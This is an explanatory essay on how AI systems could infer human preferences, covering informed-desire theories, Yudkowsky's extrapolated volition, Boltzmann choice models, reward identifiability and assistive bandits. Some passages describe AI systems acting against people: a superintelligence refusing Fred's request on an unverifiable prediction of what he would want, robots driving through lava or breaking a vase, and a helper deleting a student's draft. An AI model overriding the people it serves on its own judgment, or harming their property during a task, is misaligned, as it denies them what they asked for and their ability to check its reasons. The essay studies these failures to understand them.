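Velleman argues against Brandt that the same information can take many forms, and that the form affects what people want. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die of it. A researcher could describe a green sky with a graph of wavelengths, a photograph or a novel about a child who grows up under it. These descriptions could all be accurate and still lead people to want different things. Brandt required the person to picture the facts vividly, but there is more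 than one vivid way to picture them.

Giving the person every version of the information doesn't fully solve this, because they would have to meet the versions in some order and with some emphasis. A better reply follows from Sobel's account of why information matters. If the purpose of information is to show accurately what an option would be like, a form that misleads people about the experience is worse than one that doesn't. The graph of wavelengths is a poor guide to what living under a green sky would be like.

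That reply works for experiences, but it gives no method for picturing the sky after one's own death, or a change that affects eight billion people in different ways. In such cases, an observer could accept only the preferences that stay the same when the options are presented in many fair ways, and treat the rest as unsettled.

### Extrapolating what people want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to the design of a superintelligent machine. It begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

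The machine would work out humanity's volition in a similar way, from what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also model how people would influence one another as they developed. It would then act on wishes that were strong and widely shared. Yudkowsky does not specify the procedure for calculating this, which he calls "something complicated".

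He does specify three ways it could go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the correction about the diamond at once, so its distance is short. If the distance were long, Fred wouldn't understand his own extrapolated wishes.

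Most of the philosophers' objections also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, but these measures offer a way to handle them. If Fred would reach different conclusions after living different lives, or after learning the same facts in a different form, the machine could count the disagreement as spread. Distance roughly corresponds to Rosati's worry that the informed self is a stranger. When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave the problem unresolved and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. This is an advantage over a theory that has to give an answer for every pair of lives.

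The measures also affect what the machine may do. Yudkowsky wants it to be easier for distant future selves to prevent something than to require it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. By the same rule, a prediction that humanity would eventually love a green sky would not be enough to justify turning the sky green.

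Rosati's objection is harder to answer. Yudkowsky says that when one human is helping another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He doesn't extend this rule to a superintelligence, because a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him. So the machine could refuse Fred something because it predicts that a hypothetical, fully informed Fred would not want it, and the real Fred would have no way to check that prediction. The machine would also need to measure spread and distance correctly, which requires much of the knowledge about Fred that it lacks.

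### Values before preferences

All these proposals assume that we should look for a preference, though perhaps an improved one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values cannot be weighed on a common scale. A reward function records the result of the weighing but omits the reasons and values behind it. It also sets an exact exchange rate between values where the person may have none.

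On this view, a woman who has never thought about a green sky has values that bear on it, but no hidden ranking of skies. She may care about beauty, her memories of particular evenings, and not letting anyone alter what belongs to everyone. A machine that modelled these values accurately could predict what she would say and why. If beauty counted in favour of the green sky and her memories against it, the machine might also find that she had no answer until she decided how much each mattered to her.

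Values are less help with durian, because nobody works out from their principles whether they will enjoy a taste. The question about the sky is partly like this too. A woman could approve of a green sky for every reason she could think of, and then find that it made her feel sick.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a different goal for AI systems. They want a system to follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. A machine restoring the climate would then not have to find out whether people would like an orange sky. A decent contractor fixing a roof doesn't repaint the street, even if the neighbours have never said what colours they prefer, and a similar standard could rule out changing the sky's colour even if nobody had mentioned it.

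A general rule against altering shared surroundings makes ignorance of people's preferences less dangerous, but it doesn't remove the need to learn them. The rule would also forbid changes people might welcome, so they would sometimes have to negotiate exceptions. If somebody proposed a green sky, the negotiators would want to know how people would feel living under one, and none of them would have seen it.

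## Why does behaviour say nothing about a feature that has never varied?

People have made a great many choices under a blue sky and none under a green one. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), in the interview where he gave the coffee example, Russell counted everything people have ever written, filmed or broadcast as evidence of their preferences. Even with that much evidence, a machine could not work out how people feel about the colour of the sky, and a short calculation shows why.

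Suppose a woman has to choose between two flats. Flat A has three rooms and a 30-minute journey to work, while flat B has two rooms and a 10-minute journey. An observer who wants to learn her reward function can list the features of each flat and assume that she gives each feature a weight. To get the value of a flat, the observer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. If a room is worth 2 to her and each minute of travel costs her 0.05, then:

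U(A) = 3 × 2 − 30 × 0.05 = 4.5

U(B) = 2 × 2 − 10 × 0.05 = 3.5

People sometimes pick the worse option, so observers often use a model called Boltzmann choice, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. It assumes that the woman knows her own weights, which is not true of someone who is still learning what she likes. The probability that she chooses flat A is:

P(A) = e^(βU(A)) / [e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B))] = 1 / [1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B)))]

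β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she rarely makes a mistake. If β is 1, she chooses flat A 73 per cent of the time, because it is worth 1 more to her than flat B. If it were worth 2 more, she would choose it 88 per cent of the time. An observer who sees many such choices can therefore learn how much more she values one option than another, as well as which she prefers.

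Both flats are under a blue sky. If that is worth *w* to her, flat A is worth 4.5 + *w* and flat B is worth 3.5 + *w*. The difference is still 1, so she still chooses flat A 73 per cent of the time. This holds whether *w* is 50 because she loves blue skies or −50 because she hates them. In the formula, e^(β*w*) multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose the observer begins with even odds on whether she would prefer a blue sky or a green one. After each choice, the observer updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

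new odds = old odds × P(choice if she prefers blue) / P(choice if she prefers green)

When she chooses flat A, both probabilities are 0.73, so the observer multiplies the odds by 1. The same happens with every later choice, so the odds are still even after a million choices. If the observer had begun at three to one in favour of blue, the odds would still be three to one.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that adding the same amount to a feature everywhere in the environment does not change what an observer concludes about the weights. Its example is a robot whose designer tested it only on dirt and grass and forgot that it might meet lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot should not trust the weight it has. In the paper's simulations, a robot that took its instructions literally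 drove through the lava.

The sky's value cancels under any rule in which choices depend only on differences in value, including Boltzmann choice and perfect rationality. It would not cancel if people chose each option in proportion to its total value. By that rule, the woman would choose flat A 56 per cent of the time if the sky meant nothing to her, and about 50 per cent of the time if a blue sky added 50 to both flats. An observer who believed in the rule could infer from near-even choices that she valued something common to both flats, but couldn't tell whether it was the sky, gravity or breathable air.

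People make some choices that involve the sky, such as paying extra for a roof terrace, but the view of the sky comes with fresh air, daylight and somewhere to put a chair. If the woman will pay 4 more for a terrace, the observer learns only what all these things are worth to her together. The blue might account for all 4 or none of it. Even if the observer could separate it out, they would learn how much she likes blue compared with a ceiling, but not what she would think of green.

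### Learning about the sky from other choices

So far the observer has treated the woman's feelings about the sky as unrelated to everything else about her. If the observer's prior instead links them to something that does affect her choices, those choices can provide indirect evidence about her feelings.

Suppose that half of all people are attached to familiar things. Of these, 90 per cent would dislike a new sky, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Before seeing the woman do anything, the observer puts the chance that she would dislike it at:

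0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The observer then sees her turn down a better flat so that she can stay in her old street, and go back to the same village every summer. If an attached person is nine times as likely as anyone else to behave like this, the chance that she is attached rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance that she would dislike a new sky rises too:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The observer has learned something about her preference from choices that did not involve the sky. Russell seems to make the same kind of inference when he guesses that people would mostly be upset by the change itself.

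The accuracy of the inference depends on the 90 and 30 per cent figures, which the observer cannot get by watching people react to new skies. The observer may have based them on reactions to new coins or a redesigned town square. A second observer might think that people with settled home lives cope better with changes elsewhere, and put the figures at 40 per cent for attached people and 60 per cent for the rest.

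| Chance that she is attached to familiar things | Chance that she would dislike a new sky, first observer | Chance that she would dislike a new sky, second observer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 84% | 42% |
| 100% | 90% | 40% |

Both observers watch the same woman and reason correctly, but one becomes more confident that she would dislike a new sky colour and the other becomes less confident. Watching her longer widens their disagreement. No choice she makes under a blue sky could show which of them is right.

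### Does a machine become certain only when it is right?

On Mindscape, Russell said that Bayesian inference "only reaches certainty when it's correct", as long as the prior is broad enough to cover every set of preferences people could have. He admitted that this condition is hard to meet. A machine that became certain would be like Jeeves, the butler in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what his employer wants and so doesn't need to ask.

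Russell's claim is right under his conditions. A machine could become certain of something false only if the evidence kept favouring the falsehood over the truth. Behaviour that results from a person's true preferences will almost never do that indefinitely, provided the machine gave the truth some probability at the start and has a correct model of how preferences lead to choices.

Russell's claim is less reassuring about the sky than it sounds. A machine that stays at even odds is never wrongly certain, but it also gets no closer to the truth. A machine with the first observer's prior could even come to favour the wrong answer. If the woman is one of the 10 per cent of attached people who would welcome a new sky, the machine will end up 90 per cent confident that she would dislike it, and will stay there however long it watches her. A butler who acted on that estimate would be wrong about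 her for life, although Russell's claim would still hold, because 90 per cent is not certainty.

A broad prior keeps the machine from being falsely certain, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A narrow prior is worse. If the designers left out the possibility that someone might like a green sky, the machine would be certain from the start that nobody does.

### Clues in the state of the world

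When people's choices don't reveal a preference, a machine could look at the world those choices have left behind. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room, yet the vase is unbroken. That would be unlikely if she didn't mind breaking it, so the robot infers that she does mind and goes round it.

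To do this, the robot considers many reward functions that Alice might have. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have acted that would leave the room as it is now. It then favours the reward functions that make the room's current state most likely.

Suppose Alice would have a 10 per cent chance of knocking the vase over each day if she didn't care about it, and a 1 per cent chance if she did. The vase would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of surviving 30 days if she didn't care, and a 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, chance if she did. A robot that began with even odds and saw the vase intact after 30 days would be about 95 per cent sure that she cared. The robot would learn much less from the carpet, because it would look the same whether or not Alice liked it.

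As with the carpet, the sky would still be blue today whether people loved the colour or hated it, because nobody could have changed it. The probability of a blue sky is 1 in both cases, so the odds stay even, and ten thousand years of blue skies are no better evidence than 30 days. By contrast, governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so its survival is some evidence that people wanted to keep it.

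Shah and colleagues recognised this limit. They note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but a robot using their method would not infer this preference because human effort did not put the oxygen there. They considered this unimportant for household robots but thought it might matter for more capable systems. Oxygen is an easier case than the sky, however, because its supply varies from place to place, so a machine could learn that people want it by watching them carry cylinders up mountains.

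The method can also fail inside a single room. In one test, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would never have broken it whether she cared about it or not, so the robot gave the vase a weight of almost zero and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

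Another robot in the tests was penalised for any change to the features of the room. It avoided breaking the distant vase without any information about Alice's preferences, and a similar penalty would protect the sky. But when the task was to keep a toy train running and the instructions didn't mention the train, that robot did not put in the battery the train needed. The robot that inferred preferences from the state of the room did put it in, because one battery was already missing and the train was still running.

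### What unlimited data would leave open

A reward function is only partially identifiable if other reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function.

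Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose that a person gains 5 points on entering a room and loses 5 on leaving it. Anyone who passes through ends up with the same total as before, so the points give them no reason to change their route. More generally, an observer can attach a number Φ(s) to each state s of the world and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

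Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this change potential shaping, and it never affects which course of action is best. An observer cannot tell from behaviour whether someone enjoys arriving at a café or drinking the coffee, but a machine can help her get there without that information. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as a property of the model that no estimation method can remove.

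The ambiguity about the sky is different. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited observations of Boltzmann choice place no restriction on the reward for changes that the person could never bring about or encounter. An observer can learn more from comparisons, in which people say which of two courses of events they prefer. But if every comparison is between things that can happen in the present environment, the reward for anything that cannot happen there is still completely open. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about behaviour to environments with continuous states and actions. Apart from potential shaping, the reward is free to vary on events that have zero probability under the observed behaviour, such as, at present, a green sky.

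This gap does no harm as long as the machine cannot change the sky's colour either. If every plan it could choose leaves the sky blue, the weight on blue cancels out of its decisions just as it does out of the woman's. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) similarly says that the ambiguity did not matter in much earlier research, because every reward function that fitted the data was equally good for the purpose. It became a problem when researchers tried to use a learned reward function in a new environment. A machine that can repair the climate is in a new environment in this sense, because it can produce skies that nobody has lived under.

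A much smaller change can have the same effect. Suppose a man goes on picnics in a place where half the days are sunny and half are wet, and he can't tell in advance which it will be. He might value a sunny picnic at 10 and a wet one at 0, or he might be an eccentric who values them the other way round. Either way, a picnic is worth 5 on average, so he goes if staying at home is worth 4. If he moves somewhere with sun on 90 per cent of days, a picnic is worth 9 on average to the sun-lover, who will still go, and 1 to the eccentric, who will stay at home. An observer who had seen only his decisions before the move could not have predicted which he would do. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when rewards depend on how an action turns out, watching someone in one environment may not guarantee anything about what they would want where the odds are different.

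Observers can reduce the ambiguity by watching people in several environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated maze with three goals. The expert always went to the goal at the top right, so observers who left the maze unchanged discovered only that one. Observers who redesigned the maze at random also failed to find all three, because the expert could usually still reach the first. Those who used what they had learned so far to redesign the maze forced the expert towards a new goal each time and found all three in three rounds.

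*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an observer can learn enough to predict behaviour in a new environment, without fully identifying the reward function, if the observed environments differ from one another in the right way. To learn a preference about the colour of the sky, however, the observer would need at least one environment where the sky is another colour.

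Variation can also mislead an observer who overlooks part of the situation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if a model leaves out people's beliefs and constraints, the reward it learns may reflect those as well as their preferences. A commuter who takes the bus because she has no car would then seem to prefer the bus. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a further complication, in which players respond to one another's strategies. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies can be unable to recover a player's exact reward, and in some games cannot even find a reward that reliably predicts how the player would respond to other strategies.

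### When the observer doesn't know how people go wrong

All of these results assume the observer knows how people turn preferences into choices. An observer who is wrong about this can become certain of something false, even with a broad prior over preferences. For example, they might become sure that Russell's blundering chess player wanted to lose.

An observer could try to avoid this by working out people's preferences and their irrationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

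Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more environments does not help, since the planner can include what they do there too.

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any could be:

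- The person wants nothing and just behaves that way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always fails.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation has to add the size of each bias, including how far a Social Security number shifts what a student will pay for wine and why the shift is a different size for chocolate. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite, in which every preference is reversed and the planner reverses everything again.

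A machine that tries to help could do badly as a result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone cannot provide these. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably already share some of these assumptions.

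Russell replied to this argument on the Future of Life Institute podcast, using the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game he played, but was so irrational that he kept playing the best move he could find. His delight at winning would then be a failed attempt to look miserable. Russell thinks this interpretation makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigns whenever he has an obvious checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say that he really wants to win.

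Russell therefore proposes assuming that people are minimally rational, meaning that they generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal prefers the money. Observers can start from such easy cases and work towards harder ones, where people may be making mistakes.

The reply seems right about Kasparov, but minimal rationality is an assumption linking preferences to behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann said observers would need one. Russell said that he and Armstrong probably differed only in emphasis. He adds that we have reason to accept this particular assumption, because without it we would hardly know what we meant by a preference.

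Russell's assumption of minimal rationality is most useful when people know what they are choosing between. Everyone knows what a $1,000 bill is for, but Harriet is wrong about her own taste when she avoids durian, even though avoiding it seems to her the obvious choice. An observer can use the assumption to interpret an easy choice, but nobody has had a choice about the colour of the sky. If people could switch the sky between green and blue, and nearly all of them left it on blue after trying both, the assumption would justify concluding that they preferred blue. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still allow the opposite conclusion, but hardly anyone would take that conclusion seriously.

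Assumptions that work for ordinary mistakes are harder to find. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who attributed this to a love of short-term rewards might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine that tried to help on that basis would delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

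Researchers tested whether a neural network could learn the biases of simulated people, so that nobody had to guess them. Assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks was not enough, because the same behaviour would also fit someone who had the opposite reward function and was trying to do as badly as possible by it. The researchers therefore added either the assumption that people come fairly close to getting what they want, or the assumption that the observer already knows what they want in some of the tasks. Learning the biases then worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network modelled planning so inaccurately that its errors outweighed this gain. A more accurate network might reverse that result, but it would still need one of the two assumptions.

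## What can be learned by watching someone who is still finding out what they like?

People who are new to something often try several kinds before they know which they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film watcher who tries a range of genres before deciding she enjoys thrillers most. The usual Boltzmann model doesn't fit her, because she chose her early films to find out what she liked.

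Suppose her first twelve films on a streaming service are five comedies, four westerns, two romances and one thriller, because she picks them in the order the menu lists them. She loves the thriller and watches little else from then on. An observer who treated the first twelve choices as informed would rank comedies highest and thrillers lowest. With β at 1, choosing comedies five times as often as thrillers would mean that comedies were worth about 1.6 more to her. Her later choices would correct the observer about thrillers, but the observer would still believe she preferred westerns to romances, when she had watched more westerns only because they came earlier on the menu.

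She has never watched a horror film. If she liked horror as much as thrillers, and knew it, she would choose each about half the time, and the chance of her picking the thriller on 20 nights in a row would be about one in a million. An observer who assumes that she knows her own tastes will therefore be almost certain that she likes horror less. But she may be avoiding horror only because she expects to dislike it. How much she would really enjoy it can't affect her choices until she has watched one, so 20 refusals are equally likely whether she would love horror or hate it. The observer couldn't learn her taste in sky colours either, but she never had a choice about those, whereas she could choose horror every night, so avoiding it looks like a judgement.

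Her refusals are still some evidence that she would dislike horror if people can partly predict their own reactions. If people's guesses about untried genres are right 70 per cent of the time, an observer who started with even odds should be 70 per cent sure that she would dislike it. The observer should be no surer after a thousand refusals than after one, because they all come from the same guess.

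### Wrong about the noodle shop

Earlier research dealt with people who are mistaken about the world rather than about themselves. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulated someone walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. She might be wrong about which places were open, and she might give in to temptation. They used Bayes' rule to work out which of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses best explained her route.

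They modelled temptation by multiplying the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*). If *k* is 1 and each step is one day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to her today, so she would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 to her today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

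In one test, the walker ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, she took a long route that avoided the doughnut shop, as someone might who wanted the café and didn't trust herself to walk past the doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas counting visits would have favoured the doughnut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, though the margin of error included an even split.

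The model also had to allow for a noodle shop that had closed. If the walker believed it was open, heading towards it was evidence that she liked noodles. Otherwise, her route was equally likely whether she liked them or not. For much the same reason, the film watcher's record isn't evidence of whether she likes horror. But the walker knows exactly how much she likes noodles and is wrong only about the shop, whereas the film watcher doesn't yet know her own tastes and learns more about them with each film.

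### A machine that helps with the trying

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) includes this second kind of ignorance in the problem. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with different, unknown payouts. A player must divide her time between finding out which machine is best and playing the one that seems best so far. In the assistive version, she asks for a machine each round, and a robot decides whether to give her that one or another. She then finds out how good it was, but the robot sees only her requests.

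One everyday example is a robot helping someone arrange her desk. If the robot assumes she knows what she wants, it will settle on the arrangement she uses most, but if it allows for her still learning, it might show her one that is better for her posture and that she would never have tried.

A robot can easily help someone who knows what she likes but occasionally asks for the wrong thing. It gives her whatever she has asked for most often, and the expected total loss from its mistakes stays finite however long they go on. But if she is still learning what she likes, the same rule can make her mistake permanent. For example, a film watcher might always value comedies at 5, while three thrillers in four are worth 9 to her and the rest are worth 1, so thrillers are better on average, at 7. If her first thriller is a bad one, and she always asks for whatever has gone best so far, she will start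 asking for comedies. Once the robot is playing only comedies too, she can't discover her mistake, and every further request looks like more evidence that she loves them.

Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this if she asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The robot keeps giving her every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows her most frequent request. The occasional thriller moves her average for thrillers towards 7, so her requests change and the robot follows them. The forced trials take up a shrinking share of her evenings, so the average enjoyment she loses per film falls to zero.

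A person who is bad at learning what she likes can still be easy for a robot to help. Consider someone who chooses between thrillers and comedies each evening, repeating her last choice if she enjoyed it and switching if she didn't. If she enjoys nine in ten thrillers and half of all comedies, she switches after a tenth of the thrillers and half of the comedies. In the long run she spends a sixth of her evenings on comedies, and she never improves. But her next request shows the robot whether she enjoyed the last film, so the robot can keep the records that she doesn't and choose as well as if it had observed her enjoyment directly.

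The simulations ran for 50 rounds with four options, each of which either paid out or didn't when chosen. People who followed the repeat-or-switch rule with a robot's help fell 3.5 payouts short of what the best option would have given them, only slightly worse than the best unaided strategy, which fell 3.2 short. But the robot needed the right model of the person. A learner who nearly always asked for the option with the best record got 2.1 more payouts than she would have alone if the robot modelled her correctly, and 4.0 fewer if it assumed she already knew how good each option was. For four of the five learning strategies, a robot that made this assumption was worse than no robot.

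Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot had to decide each round whether to choose for the person or let her choose. When they trained it to help a learner, it began by giving her each option so she could find out what they were like. Then it let her choose and watched, and finally it gave her the option it inferred was best. A robot trained to help an informed person skipped the opening trials.

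Every person in these tests was simulated by a simple program. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people who dislike risk, but let the robot see the rewards. This removes the main difficulty of inferring what someone enjoys from what she requests.

### What a change of mind can reveal

An observer can sometimes learn more about the preferences of someone who is still learning than of someone who is fully informed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine a person choosing between two actions, where one usually produces an apple and the other a banana. The observer sees which fruit she gets, but not how much she enjoys it. If instead each action is equally likely to produce either fruit, an informed person has no reason to prefer one action,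 so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A learner who doesn't know the odds may get an apple and try the same action again, which suggests that she likes apples. If she switches, she probably wanted a banana.

They also simulated people crossing a five-by-five grid that contained a hole and two rewards. There were 25 possible sets of preferences, so a random guess had a 4 per cent chance of being right. After 181 journeys, an observer who wrongly assumed that a learner already knew her preferences gave the true ones a probability barely above 4 per cent. Mistakes about how she learned usually did less harm. In the grid, though, people who knew what they wanted and rarely made mistakes revealed more about their preferences than learners did.

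The moment when someone gives up on an option can show how much worse she finds it. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied learners who try all the options in turn and drop one when its average falls behind the best average by more than a certain margin. The margin starts wide, because a few tries prove little, and narrows in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* tries of each option. When she drops an option, the gap in value must be roughly equal to the margin at that point:

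gap ≈ c/√n

If the film watcher drops westerns after 4 tries and comedies after 16, the gap between thrillers and westerns is about twice the gap between thrillers and comedies, since √16 is twice √4. An observer who also knows the constant *c* can work out the size of each gap. These estimates would be very rough with so few films, but Guo and colleagues proved that they become exact as the number of tries grows.

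This works only if her behaviour depends on how much more she likes some genres than others. If she decides in advance to watch three films of each genre and then stick with the best, her choices reveal her favourite but not how much less she likes the others. She would have watched three westerns whether she found them slightly dull or unbearable.

Guo and colleagues also proved a limit that no observer can beat, even one who knows exactly how the person learns. For rewards between 0 and 1, and an option that the person is expected to try *n* times, there are always cases in which the average error is at least:

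1/16 × min(1/√n, 1)

Quadrupling the number of times she tries an option halves this minimum error. If she never tries an option, the minimum stays at 1/16 however long the observer watches her choose other things. The actual error could be far larger than the minimum.

### Two models of someone who learns

Guo's observer has to know how the person learns, which an observer of real people seldom does. Russell and three co-authors asked in their 2026 paper what an observer could infer from weaker assumptions. In their set-up, a learner makes *T* choices and finds out after each how rewarding it was. An observer, whom they call the predictor, sees only the choices and updates an estimate of the learner's reward function after each one.

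One of their models assumes only that she does well in the long run. Her regret is the difference between what she would have got by choosing the best option every time and what she actually got:

regret = T × R\*(best option) − [R\*(a₁) + R\*(a₂) + … + R\*(a_T)]

Here R\* is her true reward function and a₁ to a_T are her choices. She is a *no-regret* learner if her regret is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than *T*, so that her average regret per choice falls towards zero. Despite the name, she does have some regret. If thrillers are worth 0.9 to the film watcher and everything else 0.4, her eleven early films in other genres give her a total regret of 5.5. If she then watches only thrillers, her average regret per film is 0.055 after 100 films and 0.0055 after 1,000.

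The other model gives her estimates of her own tastes, which improve with experience. At each step she follows the Boltzmann rule, but applies it to her current estimate R̂ and not to the truth:

P(she chooses a at step t) ∝ e^(βR̂_t(a))

Her estimates must converge on R\*, in the sense that the sum of her largest errors at each of *T* steps grows more slowly than *T*. Because β stays fixed, she goes on choosing inferior options some of the time however much she learns, so she would not count as a no-regret learner unless all the options were equally good.

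The predictor's success depends on what we want the estimate for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use several measures of error, each added up over all *T* estimates:

- *Best-response distance* is how much reward she would lose if someone always gave her the option that the estimate ranked highest.
- *KL divergence* measures how far the choice probabilities implied by the estimate are from those implied by her true rewards.
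- *Norm-based error* compares the reward numbers themselves, for instance by taking the largest mistake about any option.

If the total error grows in proportion to *T*, the predictor is not improving. If it grows more slowly, the average error falls towards zero.

### Her favourite, but not how much she likes it

For a no-regret learner, finding the best option is easy. The predictor assumes that whatever she chose last time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the opening guess can cost at most 1. After that, each of the predictor's mistakes repeats one that she made a step earlier, so the total error is at most:

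1 + f(T)

This result is for the *stateless* case, in which she faces the same options in the same situation every time. If her situation changes, for example between evenings alone and evenings with children, the predictor can copy the last choice she made in the same situation. The 1 in the formula then becomes the number of situations.

This guarantee is limited. A predictor that copies yesterday's choice learns that she likes thrillers only after she has learned it herself, so it could never suggest a genre she would enjoy more. The same kind of rule kept the film watcher on comedies when the robot controlled what she saw. The theorem avoids that problem by assuming that the predictor only observes her choices and that she will find the best option herself.

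A person's choices may not reveal how much reward she gets from each option, even when she has no regret. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night from the beginning. Thrillers might be worth 1 to her and the other three genres nothing, or all four might be worth 0.25. Her choices fit both possibilities, and she has no regret in either case because she loses nothing by always watching thrillers. The predictor's safest guess is halfway between, with thrillers at 0.625 and the other genres at 0.125, which is wrong about thrillers by 0.375 either way. The total error is 37.5 after 100 nights and 375 after 1,000.

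Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, for any method of prediction, there is a no-regret learner for whom the error in the reward numbers grows in proportion to *T*. They prove the same for KL divergence. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who recovered the sizes of rewards from particular learners that keep exploring until the evidence is clear. The new theorem assumes only that the learner does well in the long run, which allows for one who happens to start with her favourite and never looks at anything else.

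The converging Boltzmann learner does reveal how much she likes each option, because she chooses better ones more often without ever giving up the rest completely. The predictor works out the share of her past choices that went to each option, then finds the rewards that would produce those shares. The estimated gap between two options is:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(share of a / share of b)

Suppose that her true rewards would lead her to choose thrillers half the time, comedies a quarter of the time, and westerns and romances an eighth of the time each. She doesn't know this at first and spreads her first 20 films evenly. From then on she chooses at the true rates. With β at 1, the estimates would typically develop like this:

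| Films watched | Share of thrillers | Share of westerns | Estimated gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 100 | 45% | 15% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 49.5% | 12.75% | 1.36 |
| True long-run values | 50% | 12.5% | 1.39 |

The predictor doesn't need to identify which films were experiments, because their effect on the average fades. The method gives *normalised* rewards, meaning that the predictor fixes their sum, because any amount common to every genre cancels out, as the value of a blue sky did. The predictor also needs β. Without it, the predictor can determine that one gap between rewards is twice another, but not how large either is.

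Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in her own estimates grows like √*T*, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error falls towards zero. But they start counting errors only once she has tried every option, since the formula cannot give a value to an option with a share of zero. The bound also gets worse as the smallest share shrinks, and it includes a factor of 100 for an option she picks 1 per cent of the time.

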